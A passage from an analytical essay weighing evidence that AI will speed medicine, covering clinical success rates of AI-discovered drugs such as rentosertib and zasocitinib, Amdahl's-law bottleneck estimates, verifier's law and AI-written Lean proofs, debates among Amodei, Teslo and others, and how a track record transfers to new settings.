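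Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1. At PitchBook's industry rates, 52 reach Phase 2 and 15 reach Phase 3. At the rates from the 2024 count, 35 reach Phase 3. If AI improves only the Phase 1 success rate, and the Phase 2 rate stays at 29%, 25 reach Phase 3.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 100 would win approval if success rates in Phase 3 and regulatory review were the same as for ordinary drugs. Wright and colleagues put those rates at 58% and 91%.

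| Assumption | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Reach Phase 3, per 100 | Approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 15 | 8 |
| AI improves Phase 1 only (IQVIA's rate) | 75% | 29% | 22 | 11 |
| AI improves Phase 1 only (2024 count) | 87.5% | 29% | 25 | 13 |
| Both rates from the 2024 count | 87.5% | 40% | 35 | 18 |
| 2024 count in Phase 1, PYMNTS's figure in Phase 2 | 87.5% | 45% | 39 | 21 |
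| 2024 count in Phase 1, bottom of the interval in Phase 2 | 87.5% | 17% | 15 | 8 |

About half of the gain from 15 drugs to 35 comes from Phase 1, where the evidence is fairly good. The other half depends on ten Phase 2 results. If the true Phase 2 success rate is at the bottom of its interval, the whole gain disappears.

Wright and colleagues expect the overall chance of approval to rise from about 8% to about 18% if the early results persist. They assume success rates of 80% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2, with slightly better odds in the later stages. The Phase 2 rate comes from four successes among ten drugs, so much of the forecast that AI will double the success rate of drug development depends on that small sample.

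A higher Phase 1 success rate would still help even if the Phase 2 rate stayed the same, because 25 drugs would reach Phase 3 for every 15 that do now. But Phase 2 failures would rise from 37 to 62, and these are expensive because by then the company has paid for a trial in up to several hundred patients.

All of this assumes that the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 do as well in later trials as the others. They might not, because a company could use AI to produce drugs that are harmless but useless, which would raise its Phase 1 success rate and lower its Phase 2 rate. Roland considers this possibility and points out that IQVIA's data show no such drop.

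### Why Phase 1 might improve without Phase 2

Whether a drug passes Phase 1 depends largely on properties of the molecule, such as whether it is toxic at a useful dose, how well the body absorbs it and how long it stays in the blood. Chemists have measured properties like these for many compounds, so a model has plenty of data to learn from. Phase 2 usually tests whether acting on the chosen target helps people with the disease. A molecule can be safe and block its target completely, but patients may get no better because the target was the wrong one.

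In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) say they think the evidence is consistent with AI improving the early design of molecules, but does not prove that AI caused the improvement or show whether the drugs work. Primack and Rychlewski attribute the Phase 2 problem to the data on cells, which are sometimes too sparse and more often too messy. They quote Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, as saying that nobody knows how to clean up these data for machine learning, or even whether it can be done.

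Wright and colleagues suggest instead that AI has helped companies choose better targets. If so, the improvement should be largest in Phase 2, where bad targets cause the most failures, but the results so far show the opposite.

The trial results are not a fair test of AI's ability to find targets, because few of the drugs depended on it. In most of the programmes IQVIA looked at, the company used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. A smaller share used AI to find the target, and only a handful used it for both.

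### Rentosertib

The best-known drug in that last group is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico's software used data on patients' tissue to pick a protein called TNIK as the target, then generated molecules to block it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

Insilico tested the drug in a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the scarring spreads. After 12 weeks it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. *Redefining drug discovery* notes that patients on higher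 doses improved more. That pattern is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference.

This trial is the strongest sign so far that AI can find both a new target and a drug that acts on it, but it was small. Only some of the 71 patients took the highest dose or the placebo, so the comparison between the two rests on a few dozen people at most. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, while the disease progresses over years. In *AI in drug discovery*, Singh (2026) calls the result the field's first genuine clinical validation but says it needs to be confirmed in larger groups.

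Insilico has begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, and the first patient took the drug in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres, all in China. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. The same investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if the drug succeeds.

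### Zasocitinib

The drug closest to approval in the United States is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes red, scaly patches on the skin. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it and ran the large trials.

Takeda tested zasocitinib in two Phase 3 trials, of 693 and 1,108 adults with moderate to severe psoriasis. Patients took zasocitinib, a placebo or apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, 69–71% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. About 30% of zasocitinib patients had no visible psoriasis, according to PharmaShots' *Takeda Reports Topline P-III (LATITUDE) Trials Findings on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. Serious medical problems during treatment were uncommon but more frequent on zasocitinib (3%) than on apremilast (1.5%) or placebo (under 1%), as AJMC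 (2026) reports.

The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for its faster priority review process, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval.

Takeda's trial of zasocitinib is particularly useful for judging what computers can contribute. Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, as does Sotyktu, which Bristol Myers Squibb already sells. Takeda compared the two drugs directly and announced in June 2026 that zasocitinib had done better, by a statistically significant margin (Chu (2026), in *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). Since both drugs act on the same target, the difference has to come from the molecules. This is only one pair of drugs, and Nimbus and Takeda had the advantage of going second. But the comparison removes the biggest uncertainty in the aggregate counts, which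 is whether AI companies chose easier targets.

### What makes a drug "AI-discovered"

People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 after assessing more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of machine learning and physics-based simulations, which calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. Scientists have used such simulations for decades. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not call zasocitinib the first AI drug to win approval.

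Other sources have been less careful. World Pharma Today describes zasocitinib as a pill crafted by AI. S&P Global reported in March 2026 that drugs discovered with the support of AI had reached only Phase 2, although zasocitinib had already succeeded in Phase 3. Both statements are defensible because they use different definitions of an AI-discovered drug.

Rentosertib would count as AI-discovered under almost any definition, since AI supplied both its target and its molecule. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is a less obvious case. Generate Biomedicines, which is testing it in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, says it "optimized" the antibody with AI to bind very tightly and last longer in the body. A stricter judge might call the drug AI-improved rather than AI-discovered.

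The cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck is even further from being an AI-discovered drug. AI helps choose which features of each patient's tumour to target. Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI in medicine, but they regard it as making decisions about individual patients rather than developing a drug.

Whether an AI-discovered drug has succeeded in Phase 3 therefore depends on how "AI-discovered" is defined. Under a strict definition, none has yet, and the leading candidate will not have results until 2029. Zasocitinib, which counts under a looser definition, has already succeeded and could be approved within months. If the FDA approves it, many people will call it the first AI drug. How much we can learn about AI from the approval will depend on how much of the work was done with machine learning, and Nimbus itself has played this down.

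Anyone who uses the loose definition to count zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count the blood cancer drug SGR-2921 as a failure. Schrödinger, known for its molecular simulation software, designed SGR-2921 with methods much like those behind zasocitinib. The company halted development in August 2025 after two patients died of treatment-related causes, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

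### The failures

SGR-2921 failed because it was not safe enough, though the high Phase 1 success rate might suggest that AI has almost eliminated such failures. Other drugs have failed for different reasons.

Exscientia, a British AI company, and the Japanese drug company Sumitomo developed DSP-1181 to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. According to IntuitionLabs, it entered Phase 1 in 2020 after less than 12 months of research. The companies dropped it after Phase 1, although its safety profile was good. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites it as an example of a fast start that did not lead to progress in the clinic. According to the paper, decisions to drop a drug often involve competitors and business strategy as well as the drug itself.

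This case also shows how hard it is to compare success rates. Industry averages usually measure how many drugs move on to the next phase, so a safe drug that its owner abandons counts as a failure. The same drug could count as a success if the measure is how many trials met their goals. Comparing AI-discovered drugs on that measure with the industry average will make them look better than they are.

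REC-994, from the American company Recursion, reached Phase 2 as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disorder of the blood vessels in the brain. An early signal was positive, but Recursion stopped the programme, along with two others, in May 2025. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, attribute the end of REC-994 to limited efficacy. This is a reason for caution about rentosertib, whose promising early Phase 2 result has not yet been confirmed.

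BenevolentAI, based in London, had been one of the most prominent companies in the field. Its lead drug, a topical treatment for eczema, was safe but failed to relieve symptoms in a Phase 2a trial, and the company cut jobs. Its market value then fell sharply, as did those of Exscientia and Recursion. In 2024 Recursion agreed to buy Exscientia, which had also dropped a cancer drug aimed at the A2A receptor protein.

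Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the resulting drug, VRG50635, did not get past an early-stage trial. VRG50635 and rentosertib are among the few drugs that test whether AI can choose a target, and so far they have had opposite results. ALS is especially hard to treat, so this failure is weaker evidence against Verge's method than a failure in psoriasis would be.

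A list like this does not show that AI-discovered drugs do worse than others. About 90% of all drugs entering clinical trials are never approved, and about 80 in 100 would fail even at the best rates in the table above. The same caution applies to lists of promising candidates, such as Recursion's drug, which reduced polyps by 43–53% in a Phase 2 trial for an inherited condition that fills the bowel with them. *Computer-aided drug discovery* warns readers not to take its own table of AI-assisted drugs in trials as evidence that AI raises success rates.

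AlphaFold is the most famous success of narrow AI, but Isomorphic Labs, the company set up to exploit it, has no trial results yet. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but by the middle of the year it had not named a drug for human trials or treated a patient. Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, first expected trials to start by the end of 2025 and later moved this to the end of 2026. Delays of this kind are common in the industry.

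### Which drugs get into the counts

The counts would be hard to interpret even if everyone agreed on a definition, because the drugs in them are not a random sample.

AI companies have tended to choose well-studied targets. That choice makes failure less likely, however the molecule was designed. If other companies have already shown that it is safe to block a protein, the next drug to block it will probably pass Phase 1. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* credits this argument to Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI-derived programmes use established biology and chemistry, where safety and tolerability problems are rarer.

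If AI companies chose well-studied targets, that could explain much of their Phase 1 advantage. But drugs for such targets should do better in Phase 2 too, since earlier drugs will often have shown that the target matters in the disease. So if AI companies had easier targets and still did no better than average in Phase 2, their results are a little worse than they look. Comparing AI-discovered drugs with ordinary drugs aimed at the same or equally familiar targets would settle this. IQVIA's comparison matches companies by type and size, which accounts for some differences between the groups but not for a difference in targets.

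Another problem is that a substantial part of the outcome data in the 2024 count came from the companies' own announcements and not from independent registries, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out.

Unreported failures could lower the Phase 1 success rate. The count had Phase 1 outcomes for 24 of the 75 drugs, and 21 of those 24 succeeded. If 16 of the other 51 had failed unnoticed, the success rate would be 21 out of 40, or about 52%, the same as PitchBook's industry average. It seems unlikely that so many failures went unnoticed. But six would be enough to bring the rate down to 70%, the FDA's figure for all drugs, and six is much easier to believe.

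The mix of diseases probably biases the comparison in the other direction, against AI-discovered drugs. About half of the studies of these drugs were in cancer, where the long-run success rate is among the lowest in medicine, as Stańczak and Niazi note. AI-discovered drugs might therefore compare better with ordinary drugs for the same diseases than with the industry as a whole.

More results will help with the small numbers, but they will arrive slowly. In July 2026 Wu Xiaoying, who leads consulting in China for the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, described the next two to three years as "a critical validation window" (City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026)). The FDA's decision on zasocitinib falls early in that period, and the main results for GB-0895 should come in late 2028 or early 2029. Results for rentosertib, the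 only one of the three for which AI chose the target, are due just after that period ends.

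## Whether faster discovery points to large benefits

Researchers will need years to learn whether the drugs now in trials work, because they have to wait for patients to get better or worse. The organisers of the 2020 competition could check AlphaFold's predictions without such a wait, by comparing them with protein structures that laboratories had already measured. People who expect large benefits soon because of AlphaFold are assuming that solutions to other valuable problems can be checked as quickly.

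### Why AlphaFold worked

Protein structure suited machine learning unusually well, as Transformer explains. DeepMind could train its model on the Protein Data Bank, a huge archive of measured structures recorded in a standard form. The answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and structural biologists had long had ways to check one. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by experiment.

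AlphaFold learned from an archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. DeepMind sped up the last stage of that work. In a field without such an archive, researchers would have to make the measurements before they could train a similar system.

Cancer is such a field. It includes more than 200 diseases, and a useful treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell therapy. The data are also hard to collect. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and cannot follow the same cells as they become resistant to a drug. Researchers can watch a tumour evolve in a dish, but the dish leaves out the rest of the body, where tumours send chemical signals that prepare distant organs for the cancer to spread there.

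More computing power does not shorten these measurements. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that nobody can scale up a measurement such as the lifespan of a primate. A company could study a thousand animals at once, but they would not age any faster.

Simulation could replace some of this work if scientists knew the rules to simulate. Biologists have no equations for the body like the ones meteorologists have for the atmosphere, and they cannot yet list everything the body contains. AlphaFold did not work out protein structures from first principles either.

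AlphaFold's success is mainly evidence about what AI can do on molecular problems. Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia, come from a single faulty molecule, and better molecular tools may help a good deal with these. But most of the illnesses that kill people in old age have no single molecular cause.

### Where a machine can check the answer

In mathematics, a computer can fully check a proof. The programming language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved in the same way. Checking by hand is much slower. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer found a serious gap. According to Anthropic, Wiles took about a year to repair it.

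In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean version of a simplified form of that proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and found that it checked out. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he says that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the work, because number theorists already believed the proof. He was excited because it suggests that AI may soon be able to check new research as it appears.

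The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is new mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Only three months earlier, Anthropic had described a new result on the Riemann zeta function that Claude found after failing to settle the hypothesis.

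Lean's developers and users certified the proof the next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. None of this required anyone to understand the argument, which Alpöge himself does not yet fully understand.

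Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes a general rule that fits these cases: the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, lists five properties that help:

- people agree on what a good answer is;
- checking an answer takes seconds;
- a computer can check many answers at once;
- the check closely tracks the quality of the answer;
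- answers come in degrees, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly better score.

Wei's explanation is that a model learns by trial and error, so quick checks allow many more trials. They also help after training. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its own hypotheses while it looks for new results. At the other extreme, Wei says, anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

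### How far the rule holds

The record of AI-discovered drugs fits Wei's rule. So far they have done better than other drugs in Phase 1 trials, where success depends mostly on properties that laboratories can test quickly, but not in Phase 2, where it depends on whether the drug's target matters in the disease.

Wei supports his rule by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if its answers were hard to check. This weakens his evidence, because popular benchmarks leave out most of the tasks that could count against his rule.

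The rule is also hard to refute. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is easy to check and possible to solve, so a defender can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. That wait can be long. Lean could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis years before 2026, but no proof existed until models were good enough to help find one.

Language models are a partial exception. They write essays and give advice, even though people often disagree about what makes a good answer, and Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. AI's gains can therefore come early in fields where answers are hard to check, though the gains there are harder to measure and rely on.

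People can also make answers easier to check. Wei gives the example of a competition problem, where once someone has prepared an answer key, they can mark any number of answers in moments. The Protein Data Bank served as an answer key for protein structure. Jory Bell, an investor interviewed by Transformer, says he now favours biology companies that have found a new way to produce a missing data set. If such companies succeed, more of biology will have answer keys, but only as fast as the companies can run the experiments.

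A result can be easy to check without being useful. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though it confirms many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis was true. The proof is good evidence that AI is advancing quickly but much weaker evidence that patients will soon be better off, because medicine lacks the automatic check that made the proof so fast.

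### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four in discovery and six in trials. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take six years, so the process would be about 1.67 times as fast.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the work that takes up a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here *p* is 0.4, so however large *s* is, the whole process cannot become more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

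AI has shortened drug discovery. Santoro (2026) reports that Insilico went from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests in about 18 months, compared with the usual four to six years. The table shows how this speedup and some larger ones would change the ten-year example.

| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
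| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Discovery takes 18 months | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.33 |
| Trials take half as long | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Discovery is instant, trials take half as long | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Discovery is instant, trials take one year | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The last row is close to what Amodei has suggested. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo recounts that Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take about a year once AI models were better at designing drugs. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is a tenfold speed-up. For a single drug, that would require a trial of about a year.

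Medicine as a whole could speed up more than the development of any single drug, because many drugs can be in trials at once. Suppose AI makes discovery instant and finds ten times as many good candidates each year, but each one still needs six years of trials. For the first six years, only drugs already in trials would be approved, at the old rate. Approvals would then rise tenfold. After ten years, patients would have received as many new drugs as 46 years would have brought at the old rate (6 + 4 × 10), which is close to the low end of Amodei's forecast. After five years, they would have received no more than without AI.

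That calculation requires hospitals to run ten times as many trials, with ten times as many patients. If the number of trials cannot grow, most of the extra candidates will wait, and any gain must come from a higher success rate. At the most hopeful rates from the 2024 count, about 18 of every 100 drugs entering trials would be approved, compared with 8 now, or 2.3 times as many. After ten years, the total would be about 15 years' worth of drugs.

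### What higher success rates would save

Higher success rates also lower the cost of developing each approved drug, since that cost includes the drugs that fail. Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million "and often far more" for Phase 3. At PitchBook's industry success rates, this comes to about $173 million in trials per approved drug, including the trials of failed drugs.

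If AI raises only the Phase 1 success rate, to the 87.5% in the 2024 count, the figure falls by 12%. If AI instead doubled only the Phase 2 rate, from 29% to 58%, the figure would fall by 39%. Finding targets that matter in the disease is therefore worth much more than designing safer molecules. Santoro makes the same point to investors, who have mostly funded molecule design.

These savings depend heavily on the cost of Phase 3. If a Phase 3 trial costs $200 million, the two savings shrink to 4% and 13%, because most of the money then goes to those trials. All of these totals are far below the $2.6 billion that Santoro gives as the cost of bringing one drug to market, so comparing the totals with each other is more useful than the amounts themselves.

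### Faster answers from trials

Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for more and faster clinical trials, argues that Amodei confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Rats lose bone after their ovaries are removed, much as women do after menopause, so companies can tell early which drugs are likely to work. About 84% of Phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases, yet only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage trials.

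Teslo blames the size of the trials. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Osteoporosis also has cheap older drugs, which gives investors another reason not to fund new ones, so the cost of trials may be only part of the explanation. Still, the case shows that good predictions about which drugs will work do not guarantee that new drugs will keep arriving.

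Amodei's partial answer, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts this to 7%, at the usual significance level, a company needs about 2,700 patients. If the drug cuts it to 4%, the company needs about 560.

The company could instead enrol 2,700 patients for the stronger drug and get its answer in about a quarter of the time, if heart attacks happen at a steady rate and the drug works from the start. So success and speed are more closely connected than Teslo allows. The connection fails when a drug takes years to show any benefit, as a treatment for ageing probably would. A short trial may also miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

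Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker such as bone density that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and reliably predicts it. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that the FDA used surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

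AI could help to find such markers, and both Amodei and Teslo want regulators to accept more of them. But it took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials. Teslo attributes the delay to data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process. Cleverer analysis would not have fixed any of these problems. A model also has to be trained on trial data before it can be used to shorten trials, so Teslo wants many more small early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in people. She suggests copying Australia, where most such trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

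### Amodei's case

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts most of these limits. He lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living things, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The five to ten years in his forecast begin once there is what he calls powerful AI, a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies.

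He imagines powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or human technicians, and invents new ways to measure things. He thinks critics go wrong by picturing it as a way to analyse existing data. An AI like the one he imagines would weaken the argument about how easily answers can be checked. If better instruments can make answers in cancer research easier to check, AI might help to invent them.

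Amodei estimates that biology sees about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, they could come at least ten times as fast. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

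This evidence is suggestive but open to other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories, more money and better students, which help them make more. CRISPR's usefulness is also easier to see in hindsight. To know whether intelligence was what biology lacked, we would need to count the ideas that equally clever people pursued without success, but nobody keeps a record of those.

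AlphaFold plays only a small part in Amodei's argument. He mentions it as a breakthrough that has reduced biologists' scepticism about AI, but his forecast depends on AI that can do a biologist's whole job. People who cite AlphaFold to support the forecast are using a prediction tool's success as evidence about AI that would work more like a research institute. The 2026 proofs are a little closer to what he describes, because Claude agents worked on them for days with little supervision, although the work did not involve waiting for biological experiments.

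By 2026 Amodei was also saying that the benefits would not arrive automatically. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI "will simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to prepare now to accept computer predictions of toxicity and simulated control groups, and to approve drugs with striking results faster. A forecast of large benefits that depends on new laws is partly a forecast about politics, and AlphaFold's success is not evidence about whether those laws will pass.

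### Incentives and adoption

Emilia Javorsky doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle in medicine. In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), she proposes asking whether too little intelligence is blocking progress on a problem and, if so, whether today's AI can already solve it. She thinks current tools already address real gaps in drug development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the other obstacles she sees are the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives.

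Some of her examples have little to do with science. Doctors have to use a new antibiotic sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so the company that makes it sells very little. The drug tanespimycin was hard to produce and had little time left on its patent, which made it difficult to justify spending more on it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of the AI industry, quotes both examples with approval in *F Cancer*. But he thinks she underrates how much help better algorithms would provide, because people still understand biology too poorly to know which patients a drug will suit.

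If Javorsky is right about what holds medicine back, we should expect less from every kind of AI, including narrow AI, at least until governments change the incentives. If no company can make money from a new antibiotic, it hardly matters whether a specialised tool or a superintelligent one designed it. Amodei would reply that intelligence can gradually find ways around such obstacles, for example by helping to design a better trial system.

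Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect large benefits that arrive slowly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, and they write that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, they separate invention (a new method), innovation (a useful product) and diffusion (its spread through society), and they think most generative AI is still at the invention stage. They also claim that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do (summarised in Velikov, *AI as Normal Technology*).

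Diffusion adds another stage to the bottleneck calculation. If a new drug takes ten more years to reach most of the patients who need it, the whole process takes 20 years. Instant discovery would cut this to 16 years, a speed-up by a factor of only 1.25.

AlphaFold's free predictions spread much faster than that. But a scientist who relies on a wrong prediction usually loses time and money, whereas a patient may die if a doctor relies on one. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, how fast scientists adopted AlphaFold is therefore a poor guide to how fast hospitals will adopt AI. Their critics think the comparison with electricity fails for much more capable systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it plays down the changes superintelligent AI may bring.

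### Whether narrow AI is enough

If specialised tools can provide most of the benefits, society has less reason to build anything more general. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that narrow AI could deliver most of what people hope for from AGI. Supporters of this view expect these benefits to include treatments for ageing and better ways to limit climate change.

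People who think narrow AI could deliver large benefits naturally cite AlphaFold, which solved a famous problem without being able to do anything else. To generalise from it, they have to assume that the remaining problems also break down into well-defined tasks with good data, and that people will do the work of connecting the tools. In medicine, that work includes choosing targets, running trials and persuading regulators.

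Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, takes the opposite view. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for health and wellbeing than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many kinds of jobs, though he adds that what makes these agents useful also makes them risky. He argues that medical progress depends on many other industries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because hospitals could not have used them until other companies had built large plants to make liquid helium. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing.

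Barnett's example also counts against the fastest forecasts, because a helium plant takes time to build even if an AI designed it. His argument supports general agents over narrow tools only if much of the delay in medicine comes from work that agents could do.

In the ten-year example, the benefit of general agents depends on how much of the six years of trials is spent waiting to see how patients respond. If waiting took three years, and recruitment, paperwork and coordination between hospitals took the other three, a specialised tool that made discovery instant would make the whole process 1.67 times as fast. General agents that also removed the recruitment, paperwork and coordination delays would make it 3.33 times as fast. If waiting took five of the six years, the agents would make it only twice as fast. Teslo thinks that AI can already help somewhat with filing applications, choosing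 trial sites and matching patients to trials, but that it will do little to shorten trials without deep changes in regulation.

The proofs of 2026 weaken the claim that narrow AI is enough, at least in mathematics. Anthropic says that a general-purpose model, not designed specifically for number theory, wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Riemann proof also came from work with Claude. The specialised part of both projects was the checker, which is ordinary software. A supporter of narrow AI could answer that a theorem with no immediate use is a poor example of a large benefit, and that the narrow tool came first in structural biology, where the benefits are easier to see.

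Drug companies could provide better evidence over the next few years. If companies that let general agents handle their paperwork and patient recruitment begin finishing trials sooner than those that use AI only to design molecules, Barnett's case will look stronger. If both take as long as before, the delay probably comes from human biology and regulation, and neither kind of AI will shorten it much without reform.

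## Whether a good record carries over to new settings and new systems

Anyone who expects transformative AI to go well because AlphaFold did is applying one system's *track record*, its observed successes and failures, to a different system. They are also applying it to new *operating conditions*, the inputs, users and surroundings in which people test or use a system. Hospital researchers and safety engineers have studied much smaller changes, such as moving a system from one hospital to another or from winter roads to summer ones. Even after these changes, a system's track record is often much less useful for predicting how it will perform.

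### Short moves that went badly

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of it. Epic's own documents reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model's accuracy was 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays.

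The measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5, so at least half of the model's reported advantage over chance had disappeared. At the alert level the Michigan researchers examined, the model raised an alarm for 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Different definitions of when sepsis begins may explain some of the gap, but a hospital that bought the model for its published accuracy would still have been disappointed.

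A system can fail more often in a new setting even if it handles every type of case as well as before, because hard cases may be more common there. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write the overall failure rate as a weighted sum, weighting each type of case's failure rate by how often that type comes up. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. In a hospital where 1% of cases are hard, it fails 0.06% of the time. In a second hospital where 10% are hard, it fails 0.51% of the time, more than eight times as often. The buyer can correct for this by counting the hard cases in advance. This correction doesn't work for a type of case that never came up in the first hospital, because its failure rate is unknown.

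General-purpose AI shows a similar gap between tests and use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one index. In November 2026 it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

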